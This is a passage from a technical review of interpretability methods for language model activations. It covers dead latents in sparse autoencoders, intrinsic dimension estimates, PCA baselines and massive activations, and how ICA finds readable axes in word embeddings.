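### Dead latents

A low effective rank is a warning sign for SAE training because it tends to come with dead latents. Dead latents never activate on a large sample of text (10 million tokens in Wang and colleagues' definition), so they use memory and computation without contributing to the reconstruction.

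When the team trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64 on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, 55% of the latents died on attention outputs, compared with 8% on the residual stream. Attention outputs also did worse at every other dictionary size and sparsity they tried. Rank can't fully explain the dead latents, because at an L0 of 32, 46% died on the residual stream of layer 15 and only 0.3% on that of layer 23, although the effective ranks were almost the same (3,611 and 3,634).

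One plausible mechanism depends on the SAE's random initialization. A TopK SAE updates only the latents with the largest coefficients on a given token. If a few directions hold most of the variance, the latents initialized closest to them can be selected on nearly every token, leaving the others untrained.

Wang and colleagues tested a remedy based on this idea. They computed the leading 768 principal directions of the 4,096-dimensional attention outputs, projected the SAE's random initial decoder directions onto that subspace, and initialized the encoder as the transpose of the result. Training could then move the directions anywhere. In an SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, the average number of dead latents fell from 16,144 to 4. Although this revived nearly half of the dictionary, the normalized reconstruction error fell by only about 5%, from 0.334 to 0.317.

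With a million latents, the new initialization alone was not enough, so the team combined it with SparseAdam. This variant of the Adam optimizer does not update a weight when its current gradient is zero, whereas standard Adam keeps updating it using a running average of past gradients. Together the two changes cut dead latents from 87% to under 1%.

Wang and colleagues regard the cause of dead latents as unresolved. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to a causal test because it changes the spectrum directly. In one layer of Evo 1, a model of DNA sequences, the number of dead latents fell steadily as the eigenvalues were made more equal. Full whitening left no dead latents in any model tested, whereas subtracting the mean still left many when the effective rank was below about 2% of the dimensions.

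Those counts describe SAEs at initialization, so they show that an uneven spectrum can keep latents from activating at the start, but not how many would recover in training. Whitening also changes the training objective, since an error of one standard deviation then adds as much to the loss in a low-variance direction as in a high-variance one. Wang and colleagues' initialization avoids this because it doesn't change the data.

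### Intrinsic dimension from nearest neighbours

All of these measures describe flat subspaces. PCA needs three coordinates to describe a curve that spirals through a room, but the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1 because the distance along it is enough to locate any point.

TwoNN, the most common estimator, needs only two distances for each activation: r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. The volume of a ball of radius r in D dimensions grows as r^D, so in high dimensions a slightly larger ball contains many more points, and the second neighbour is barely farther away than the first. If the points are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, the average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/D. The estimate is therefore

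D ≈ n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁)

On a curve, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically 2.7 times as far away as its nearest. In 20 dimensions it is only 5% farther, and in 768 dimensions about 0.1%. A later estimator called GRIDE compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th, which makes it less sensitive to the noise that dominates at very short distances. But if the neighbourhood is too large, the curvature of the surface affects the estimate.

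Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of activations in six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Each model's highest estimate across layers was between 19.2 and 22.1, even though the models' widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used GRIDE on five larger models with 4,096 dimensions and also found values in the tens.

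In most of these models the estimate rises to a peak in the early to middle layers and then falls. In four of the five models Cheng and colleagues studied, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) reports a similar rise and fall in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions, more clearly in the MLP outputs than in the residual stream.

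### Doubts about the estimates

An intrinsic dimension estimate, such as 20, depends heavily on which activations are sampled, so it isn't a property of the model alone. Cheng and colleagues used the last token of many short texts and found that shuffling the words lowered the estimate. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used all 1,024 tokens of a single text and found that shuffling raised it. These results are compatible because the first estimate measures variation across texts, while the second measures variation across positions within one text.

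Vocabulary has a similar effect. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) initially found a higher dimension for nouns than for prepositions in Qwen3-8B. But the sample of 10,000 nouns contained more than 2,600 different words, while the prepositions included only about 43. With 25 words of each kind, each used 400 times, prepositions had the higher dimension.

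The reversal happens because activations for the same word cluster together. If a word occurs more often than the number of neighbours the estimator uses, the estimate reflects how that word's activations vary with context. If it occurs less often, the neighbours must include other words, and the estimate reflects how the vocabulary is arranged. The original comparison measured the arrangement of the vocabulary for nouns but variation with context for prepositions. The peak in the middle layers appeared either way, so it seems more trustworthy than any particular value.

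Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, find a more basic problem. The standard estimators give values that are too low on artificial data of known dimension, and the error grows rapidly as the true dimension rises. Mabrok's estimates also used only about 1,800 activations per layer, a very small sample for detecting a high dimension.

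Schulte and Rügamer also prove that a layer can't raise the intrinsic dimension if there is a limit on how much it can stretch distances, which they argue is true of nearly all network layers. The rise commonly observed in the early layers therefore can't be a rise in the true dimension. This argument works better for image classifiers than for the activations of a single token, because attention brings in information from other positions. A token's vector therefore doesn't depend only on the vector at the same position one layer earlier. The theorem limits the dimension of all the positions taken together, so the dimension at one of them could still rise.

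Schulte and Rügamer's other argument is specific to language models. A vocabulary is finite, so texts of limited length can produce only finitely many activations, and a finite set of points has dimension zero. Strictly speaking, then, the estimators are not recovering a true intrinsic dimension, but they can still describe how closely activations are packed at a chosen distance. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates rise and fall across layers much as the entropy of the eigenvalues does, and they suggest that both track how variance spreads over linear directions.

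### Why a low local dimension is compatible with thousands of features

An intrinsic dimension estimate of 20, even if roughly right, doesn't mean that 20 components would be enough. For example, each activation could lie on one of 1,000 flat pieces in a 768-dimensional space, each with 20 dimensions, its own centre and a random orientation. An activation's nearest neighbours would lie on the same piece, so TwoNN would return about 20. But the covariance matrix mixes all the pieces. In general position, 39 of them are enough to span the whole space, and with 1,000 the spectrum is close to flat. If each piece has 20 features of its own, there are 20,000 features in total, although no activation contains more than 20 of them.

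Sparse features produce this kind of geometry. If 20 of 20,000 possible features are active at a time, each combination of active features defines a 20-dimensional piece, and there are more than 10^67 possible combinations. Pieces overlap when their combinations share features.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits a mixture of factor analyzers to real activations. The model divides the activation space into regions and gives each one a centre and a small set of directions along which activations vary. It scales to thousands of regions and gives an interpretable decomposition. Activations can therefore be usefully described as many pieces, but this doesn't prove that the pieces are separate, because small flat patches can also cover a single curved surface.

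A curved surface can in fact produce the same measurements with very few features. Take the curve

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 384t, sin 384t)

with t spread evenly around the circle. It has one intrinsic dimension and only one underlying property, the angle t. Yet its covariance matrix is exactly one half times the identity, so all 768 eigenvalues are equal and every measure in the table above would give 768. A flat spectrum with a low intrinsic dimension is therefore what superposition would produce, but it isn't evidence of superposition.

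### Using the spectrum to choose a method

PCA's reconstruction error can be calculated from the eigenvalue spectrum without a trial fit. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) with k components is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues divided by the sum of all of them. In the 1/k example, 77 components leave an FVU of 0.32, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 373. If the FVU falls this slowly, PCA can't represent the activations accurately with few components, even if those components are interpretable.

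For ICA, the low end of the spectrum matters more, because whitening scales up directions with almost no variance until they count as much as the largest. A tail of near-zero eigenvalues is therefore a reason to consider dropping those components before running ICA. For an SAE, a steep spectrum is a reason to watch for dead latents and perhaps to initialize the latents in the leading subspace. Wang and colleagues found that this initialization made little difference at sites without a clear low-rank structure.

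Variance is a poor guide to which directions can be safely discarded. Keeping Llama-3.1-8B's loss close to normal required nearly all of the residual stream's dimensions, so some low-variance directions matter to the model's predictions.

The spectrum also cannot show whether ICA or an SAE would find anything that PCA misses, because every set of activations has the same covariance matrix as some Gaussian cloud with no sparse structure. The three features in a plane, for instance, had the same flat spectrum as round Gaussian noise. Distinguishing such cases requires measuring something like kurtosis, or fitting a sparse method and testing it on new text.

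Effective rank is not a measure of sparsity either. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) compared gate values, which control how strongly each neuron responds, with final neuron values in the MLP layers of Gemma and LLaMA models. Their effective ranks were similar, and both fell as a share of the width in larger models. But many more of the final neuron values than the gate values could be set to zero before the models' accuracy dropped by 1%.

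## Fitting PCA and comparing its reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder's

Of these methods, PCA takes the least compute to fit. It needs one pass over the activations and one standard matrix calculation, with no training run and almost nothing to tune. That makes it an obvious baseline for an SAE's reconstruction error, but the comparison is easy to get wrong. A PCA component has a non-zero coefficient on practically every token, while an SAE latent is active on only a few. Also, in many models a small number of tokens account for nearly all of the variance.

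### Computing the components

The sample should come from random positions in many documents, because neighbouring tokens in a text resemble each other and so hold less information than the same number of scattered ones. The PCA baseline in *SAEBench* uses 200 million activations, but the leading components need far fewer. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used one million activations to fit 65 components and 50,000 to fit only the first.

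The program keeps two running totals, the sum of the activations and the sum of the d × d products xᵀx. After n tokens with average x̄, the covariance matrix is

C = (Σ xᵀx − n x̄ᵀx̄) / (n − 1)

Subtracting the second term centres the data without another pass through it. If the average is large compared with the variation around it, the two terms are nearly equal and subtracting them loses precision, so it is safer to keep the totals in 64-bit even when the model runs in 16-bit. When a d × d table is too big for memory, incremental PCA gives an approximate answer by storing only the leading directions and updating them with each batch. This isn't necessary for a residual stream a few thousand numbers wide.

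With the first k eigenvectors of C as the rows of D, the code and the reconstruction are

z = (x − x̄)Dᵀ

x̂ = x̄ + zD

Without centring, the first component often points roughly from zero to the average activation, so PCA uses one direction to capture something close to a constant.

The sign of each component is arbitrary because an eigenvector and its negative are equally valid, and two runs of the same software may return opposite ones. A coefficient of zero means the token is average in that direction, while a large positive or large negative coefficient means it is unusual. Anyone labelling a component therefore has to read examples from both ends. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a PCA direction is active on half of the space, whereas a sparse autoencoder latent has a negative offset that keeps it at zero until the activation is some distance along the encoder direction.

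### One subspace for every token

By the Eckart–Young theorem, PCA's reconstruction of the centred data has the lowest squared error possible within a single k-dimensional subspace, at least on the data used for the fit. *Position* (2025) notes that PCA also minimizes the reconstruction loss for autoencoders whose encoder and decoder are both linear.

This limit doesn't apply to an SAE with k active latents, because different tokens can use different latents. Each reconstruction is a sum of at most k directions, but the reconstructions together can span all d dimensions. With 3,072 latents and 64 active at a time, there are more than 10^133 possible combinations, each with its own subspace of up to 64 dimensions, while PCA uses one subspace for all tokens. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an SAE will reconstruct activations better than PCA, and a badly trained one can do worse.

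Using ICA instead of PCA does not improve reconstruction. The usual ICA procedure keeps the first k principal components, whitens them and then rotates the result. Whitening and rotation are invertible, so the k ICA components span the same subspace as the k principal components and give the same reconstruction for every token. If a paper reports different errors for PCA and ICA at the same k, the cause must be something else, such as different preprocessing or a rule that keeps only some components for each token.

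### Counting coefficients

The PCA baseline in *SAEBench* includes all d principal components, so on Gemma 2 2B it has perfect reconstruction and an L0 of about 2,304. Most of the SAEs it is compared with have an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Any complete basis reconstructs perfectly, so the baseline's perfect reconstruction is not evidence that PCA has found an efficient description.

A fair comparison gives PCA and the sparse autoencoder the same number of active coefficients, k. PCA can keep the same k leading components for every token, or it can compute all d coefficients and keep the k largest in absolute value for each token. Because the principal components are orthogonal, the second method gives the lowest reconstruction error possible with k components on each token.

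L0 also excludes the information needed to identify which latents are active. When the choice of latents varies, storing or transmitting the code requires recording which ones are active as well as their values, whereas a fixed set of components requires only the values. Identifying 64 active latents out of 3,072 takes about 444 bits, or about 7 bits per active latent.

### Massive activations

Comparing reconstruction errors requires first checking where the variance comes from. In the middle layers of many language models, a few tokens have activations far larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes values several orders of magnitude above the typical scale. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these values occur in a few fixed coordinates, hardly change from one text to another, and appear mostly at the first token or at delimiters.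 *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their onset to one layer, which abruptly amplifies the first token. These values are closely connected with attention sinks, uninformative early tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention.

A few tokens with unusually large norms are enough to determine the first principal component (PC1). Suppose that 1% of tokens lie 50 units away from the others in one direction, and that the others have a total variance of 1. The gap between the two groups adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or about 25, so roughly 96% of the variance lies along that direction. GPT-2 is similar. Delisle and Tan found unusually large norms on 1.4% of tokens, and PC1 accounted for 97% of the variance in the middle layer.

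PC1 becomes dominant with depth. In Pythia-160M, PC1 explained 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 59% after the third layer and 93% after the fourth. Its share fell back to 6% after the final normalization. In untrained copies of the model, it stayed around 4% to 5% throughout.

Leaving out the first token of each text sometimes solves the problem. It reduced PC1's share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in Qwen-2.5-7B the share only fell from 99.9% to 99.7%, and in Pythia-1.4B from 96% to 92%. The safest check is to refit PCA after each exclusion.

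The model still needs this component. When Delisle and Tan replaced Llama-3.1-8B's PC1 coefficient with its overall average, the prediction loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used the average for the same token position instead, the loss stayed at 2.60, so PC1 in that model carries almost no information about the text beyond position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, even the position-specific replacement raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

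### Error outside the first component

A dominant PC1 makes the ordinary FVU nearly useless, because any method that gets this one direction right will score well. Delisle and Tan therefore measure the error after projecting PC1 out of both the error and the centred activations. They call the result content FVU. If PC1 holds a share w₁ of the variance, the two measures are related by

FVU = w₁ × FVU along PC1 + (1 − w₁) × content FVU

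SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and content FVU is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the ordinary FVU. In Qwen-2.5-7B that factor is about 890. The SAEs for that model explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. "Content" is a loose name for everything outside PC1, because later components may also reflect position or other things unrelated to meaning.

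In the main experiments, Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on activations from the middle layers of ten models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, with 64 active per token. For nine of the models, they compared these SAEs with both kinds of PCA. The table gives content FVU, and its last column is for SAEs trained after removing PC1.

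| Model | 64 fixed components | 64 components chosen per token | SAE | SAE without PC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.229 | 0.226 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 0.276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 | 0.233 |
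| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.212 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 | 0.204 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.210 | 0.208 |

The standard SAE's error is lower than per-token PCA's in every row, at 39% to 67% of it. The count slightly favours PCA, since its 64 coefficients come on top of PC1, while the standard SAE's 64 latents have to cover PC1 as well. PCA also has the advantage that its coefficients can be negative. These figures come from activations in the SAEs' training set, but the standard SAEs' content FVU was almost the same on held-out text. The largest change was in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it rose from 0.316 to 0.330.

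The extra bits needed to record which latents the SAE uses don't explain the result either, at least for GPT-2. At 8 bits per coefficient, those 444 bits could encode coefficients for about 55 more fixed components. Each would explain at most 0.7% of the content variance, the average for the 64 components before it. Fixed PCA would still have a content FVU of at least 0.15, and in practice much higher, because the eigenvalues keep falling.

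Part of the SAE's advantage comes from choosing directions separately for each token. Letting PCA choose its components for each token, instead of using the same ones for every token, closes 23% to 57% of the reconstruction gap to the SAE, depending on the model. The rest comes from the SAE having better directions, or more of them to choose from.

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, separated those two explanations, though on vectors that describe satellite images. They trained an SAE with 1,024 fixed random decoder directions, so only the encoder learned. With 16 active coefficients on 64-dimensional vectors, PCA left 30% of the variance unexplained, the random dictionary 22%, and a fully trained SAE 2.7%. On a second set of vectors with 128 dimensions, the figures were 48%, 47% and 8.4%. Learning the directions therefore helped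 far more than having many to choose from, which helped only a little. The proportions may differ for language model activations, which have many more dimensions, but Korznikov and colleagues also found much worse reconstruction when they froze random directions in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

### What SAEs leave unexplained

Even the best SAE in the table leaves over a tenth of the content variance unexplained. PCA's error is the activation's projection onto the discarded components, so it is an exact linear function of the activation. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how far this is also true of SAEs. They used linear regression to predict the SAE's error from the activation, for public SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They excluded the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to reconstruct.

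The regression predicted about half of the error overall, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Predicting only the squared length of the error worked better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Large SAEs also mostly had high errors on the same tokens as small ones.

In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, the linearly predictable part of the SAE error was smaller for wider SAEs with the same L0, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. In some other layers, the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear part contains features the SAE has yet to learn, and that the nonlinear part contains fewer of them. To check, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear part, and its latents scored about five points lower for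 interpretability. These differences support the suggestion but are too small to settle it.

A better encoder removes little of the remaining error. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder and replaced the one-step encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search for a good code with the same number of active latents. Total FVU fell by 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear part hardly changed.

They also proposed giving SAEs a small dense channel for directions that a sparse code handles badly. Delisle and Tan's SAEs without PC1 are a one-dimensional version of this. These SAEs subtract each activation's PC1 part before encoding and add it back to the reconstruction. On held-out text, this reduced content FVU by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models, probably because a standard SAE rebuilds PC1 from many partly aligned latents. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B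 and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1, which left almost none for anything else. The extra coefficient for PC1 explains little of the gain in Qwen-2.5-7B, since an SAE with 63 active latents plus PC1 kept 99% of it. PCA can therefore complement an SAE by handling PC1, the one direction that is always in use.

### The effect on the model's predictions

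Inserting the standard SAEs' reconstructions into the nine models raised the prediction loss by 0.08 to 0.24 nats per token (a nat is the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms). An increase of 0.08, as in GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B, means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 8%. In Pythia-6.9B, the worst case, it falls by about 21%. These SAEs were small and were trained on far less text than most public ones, so larger SAEs trained on more text should raise the loss less. Engels and colleagues found that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error each contributed to the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

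Removing PC1 before training reduced the damage in all nine models, by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 11% in the others. PCA alone would probably need far more than 64 components to get the loss this low, since Wang and colleagues had to keep nearly all of the residual stream's dimensions.

Ordinary FVU can even be misleading about which SAE is better. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on whitened activations from Qwen-2.5-7B. After they undid the whitening, ordinary FVU was 2.4 times that of the standard SAEs, but content FVU was 39% lower and the model's loss was also lower (2.465 versus 2.505). In GPT-2, whitening barely changed content FVU and slightly increased the loss.

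For most public SAEs, the published FVU is a reasonable guide. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, all of which exclude special tokens or rescale each activation. The ratio was 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2.

An SAE trained without large activations should also skip them when it is used, leaving the original activations in place. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for GPT-2 without these activations, and the SAEs did slightly better than standard ones on ordinary tokens. But when these SAEs also reconstructed the excluded activations, GPT-2's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAEs.

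## How ICA works, and the axes it finds in word embeddings

ICA may find more readable axes than PCA when both keep the same subspace, though it can't reconstruct activations any better. Researchers first showed this gain in readability on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector.

### Unmixing two sources

ICA separates mixed signals, such as recordings of several people talking in the same room. Each microphone picks up a weighted sum of the voices, and ICA tries to recover the voices without knowing the weights. For embeddings or activations, the sources, which correspond to the voices, are the coefficients s on the fixed directions. ICA requires them to be statistically independent, so the value of one gives no information about the others. PCA's coefficients are only uncorrelated, which Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, describes as independence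 up to the second order. Being uncorrelated constrains the average of sᵢsⱼ but not of higher-order products such as sᵢ²sⱼ².

As an example, take two sources in a plane, with directions (2, 0) and (1, 1). Each source is zero 90% of the time and otherwise 3.16 or −3.16 with equal probability, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1.

The first step is to centre the data, which changes nothing here. The second step, whitening, starts with PCA, which finds axes at 13° and 103° to the horizontal, although the true directions are at 0° and 45°. Whitening then divides the coefficient on each PCA axis by its standard deviation, which makes the variance 1 in every direction. This also makes the two source directions perpendicular, but they are still 32° away from the whitened axes. We can't find this angle from the variance, because the variance along a direction at angle θ to the first source is cos²θ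 + sin²θ, which is always 1. Requiring independence removes this freedom to rotate the axes, as De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle point out in *An introduction to independent component analysis*.

ICA looks for the least Gaussian directions because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves. The least Gaussian directions should therefore be the unmixed sources. In the example, the excess kurtosis at angle θ is 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is highest along the two sources.

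| Direction in the whitened plane | Variance | Excess kurtosis | Average log cosh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along a source | 1 | 7 | 0.247 |
| Along a PCA axis | 1 | 4.2 | 0.291 |
| Halfway between the sources | 1 | 3.5 | 0.299 |
| Any direction, if the data were Gaussian | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |

Rotating the axes by 32° therefore recovers both sources.

### The FastICA algorithm

Kurtosis depends on fourth powers, so a handful of extreme vectors can determine the result. FastICA, the most common ICA algorithm, usually measures non-Gaussianity with log cosh instead, which grows only about as fast as the absolute value. For a whitened vector u and a unit vector w, the objective is

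J(w) = (E[log cosh(u·w)] − 0.3746)²

where E is the average over the data and 0.3746 is the value for a standard Gaussian. The difference is squared because a distribution can depart from a Gaussian in either direction. Spiky distributions like those in the example have a lower average log cosh, while flat ones have a higher average.

FastICA starts from a random w and repeats two operations:

w⁺ = E[u tanh(u·w)] − E[1 − tanh²(u·w)] w

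w = w⁺ / ‖w⁺‖

This is an approximate Newton step, so it needs no learning rate. Once w points along a source, the update no longer changes its direction. The other sources are independent of u·w and have mean zero, so they average out of the first term. Both terms then lie along w, and the update can change only w's length and sign. In the example it flips the sign every time, which is why programs ignore sign when they check whether w has converged.

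To find several components at once, the parallel version updates a matrix W with one w per row, then makes the rows perpendicular again by replacing W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W. Without that step, several rows could converge on the same source.

### What the data determine

If the model is correct, only one set of independent sources can reproduce the data, apart from changes in their sign, order and scale. This holds when the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and their directions are linearly independent, which means there can be no more sources than dimensions.

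ICA can separate the sources only if at most one of them is Gaussian. After whitening, two Gaussian sources form a round cloud that looks the same under any rotation, so ICA cannot tell which directions correspond to the sources. It can still identify a single Gaussian source, because once it has found all the others, only one perpendicular direction is left. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, calls the assumption of non-Gaussianity the fundamental difference between ICA and classical multivariate methods.

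ICA cannot determine a source's scale, because doubling the source and halving its direction gives the same vector. Researchers usually give each source a variance of 1. Sign and order are also matters of convention. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) flips each axis to make its skewness positive, so that the longer tail is on the positive side, and then sorts the axes by skewness. *Axis Tour* (2024) instead arranges them so that neighbouring axes have similar meanings. Unlike PCA's ordering by variance, neither ordering implies that the first components matter most.

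The uniqueness result applies only to data that are such a mixture. On other data, FastICA still looks for the least Gaussian directions and can return as many components as there are dimensions. With too few rows, it can find spiky directions in noise. Yamagiwa and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in their multilingual experiments, which use 50,000 words in 300 dimensions.

### Readable axes in word embeddings

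Yamagiwa and colleagues trained 300-dimensional word vectors with word2vec, which gives words similar vectors if they occur in similar contexts. They ran ICA on the vectors and labelled each axis by its highest-scoring words. One axis had "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" near the top, and another had "cars" and "ferrari". Many words scored highly on two axes. "Ferrari" combined the axes for cars and Italian, "kurosawa" combined film and Japanese, and "sushi" combined Japanese and dishes.

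The baselines were three other rotations of the same whitened vectors, including PCA and varimax, a classical method from factor analysis. The first measure was an intruder test, which takes the top five words on an axis and adds an intruder, a word that scores low on that axis but high on another. The test result is the intruder's average distance from the five words divided by their average distance from each other.

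For the second measure, the researchers kept only the few largest coefficients of each word and set the rest to zero. They tested the resulting vectors on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", counting an answer as correct if the right word was one of the ten nearest.

| Measure | PCA | Varimax | ICA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intruder distance ratio | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.57 |
| Analogy accuracy, 1 coefficient per word | 2% | 7% | 18% |
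| Analogy accuracy, 10 coefficients | 13% | 18% | 37% |
| Analogy accuracy, 100 coefficients | 48% | 49% | 52% |
| Analogy accuracy, all 300 | 54% | 54% | 54% |

The values in the last row have to be equal because rotations don't change distances or angles. ICA's advantage is that it concentrates the useful information about a word in fewer coefficients, but ten coefficients are still not enough to match the full vectors.

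On whitened data, varimax maximizes the sum of the fourth powers of all the coefficients, which amounts to ICA with kurtosis as its measure. The gap between the last two columns therefore suggests that the choice of measure matters a lot, probably because a few extreme words dominate the fourth powers.

However, the distance ratio partly favors ICA because ICA optimizes for spiky axes. The top five words on a spiky axis all have large coefficients there and the intruder has a small one, so that axis alone increases the intruder's distance from the group. A fairer test is to ask people whether the words belong together.

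### Intruder tests with people and language models

Musil and Mareček (2022) ran such a test in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, using 512-dimensional word2vec vectors they had trained on a large collection of mostly news text. Each question showed the four most extreme words on one side of a component and an intruder from another component. There were 1,024 questions, one for each side of the 512 components.

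Three people answered the questions for ICA and for the original word2vec coordinates. GPT-3.5 also answered them for PCA. Because the model tended to pick words in certain positions in the list, the researchers asked it each question five times, with the intruder in a different place each time, and counted the question as correct if at least three answers were right.

| Intruders found, out of 1,024 | word2vec coordinates | PCA | ICA |
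| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (average of three) | 317 | not tested | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 274 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | not tested | 524 |

Random guessing would find about 205 intruders. If people always found the intruder on readable sides and guessed on the rest, about 276 sides were readable for ICA and 141 for the original coordinates. ICA did clearly better, but only about half of its components had a readable side by this test.

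Most components seem to have a meaning on only one side, so a perfect score is unrealistic. For about 70% of them, the words that scored higher on that component than on any other were mostly on one side of zero. Musil and Mareček suggest that these are the interpretable components and that the others mostly contain noise. PCA did slightly worse than the original coordinates, which they attribute to PCA packing as much variance as possible into the first few components.

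They also found that multiplying two components picks out words that fit both meanings. With vectors trained on fiction, the words with the highest product of a sound component and an animal component included "growl", "barking" and "purr". Multiplying the sound component by a door component gave "click", "clang" and "creak". The examples are hand-picked, but they show that a component can be useful in combinations that nobody considered when labelling it.

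The components also reflect the text used to produce the embeddings. In the news vectors, one component grouped the surnames of famous people called David. Some datasets give components that are easier to interpret than others. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) applied ICA to models that turn whole texts into vectors. For an English–Finnish translation dataset, the words that best matched one important component were about Finnish and translation. For two other datasets, the words formed no clear category.

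### Matching axes across languages and models

If ICA's axes came from accidents of training, separately trained embeddings should have different axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this by running ICA separately on English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese embeddings from fastText, a relative of word2vec. They then used translation pairs to correlate each English axis with each axis of the other languages, and matched the most similar ones.

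Among the 100 best-matched axes, ICA's lined up across languages much more clearly than PCA's. The first five ICA axes concerned first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. The matching picks the highest of 90,000 correlations for each pair of languages, which would make any method's axes look somewhat better aligned, including PCA's.

Translation is a stricter test, because it uses all of a word's coefficients. After matching the axes, the researchers looked for each English word's nearest neighbour in five European languages. That neighbour was the correct translation 19.5% of the time with ICA and 0.9% with PCA. A linear map fitted directly to translation pairs reached 84.7%. The ICA axes correspond across languages, but not closely enough to translate most words.

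In another experiment, the researchers multiplied each language's vectors by a different random matrix. ICA's accuracy hardly changed, at 18.6%, whereas the accuracy of the best rotation learned from translation pairs fell from 85.0% to 18.7%. The theory predicts ICA's stability, because whitening undoes the stretching and ICA finds the rotation again, so the result doesn't depend on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

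Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, checked how reliable the axes are. FastICA starts from a random point, so they ran it ten times on fastText vectors in three languages and grouped the components that recurred. Of the 300 groups per language, 118 in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese passed their reliability threshold.

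They then took the 118 most reliable axes from each language and tested statistically for matches. Of the English axes, 37 had a match in Japanese or Chinese, and 26 had a match in both. Some of the Japanese and Chinese axes had not passed the threshold, which may have lowered the count. Still, the 2023 paper's title calls the axes "universal", which overstates how many of them the languages share.

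Yamagiwa and colleagues also matched fastText axes with those of BERT, an early transformer whose vectors depend on context. On the axis for ships and the sea, "shore" had a high coefficient when it meant the edge of the sea, but nearly zero in the phrase "shore up". They also ran ICA on five image models and matched the axes with one another and with English words. One axis matched pictures of bottles and beer with the words "beer", "bottle" and "wine". The image model used as the reference had learned from images paired with text, which makes a match with words less surprising, but axes from several of the other image models matched its axes too.

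### The components are not independent

The components ICA finds in word embeddings are not independent, although the method assumes they are. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) averaged sᵢ²sⱼ² across words, where sᵢ and sⱼ are a word's scores on two components. For independent components with a variance of 1, this average is 1. For a component about DNA and one about acids, it was 2.32, because words such as "ribose" score highly on both.

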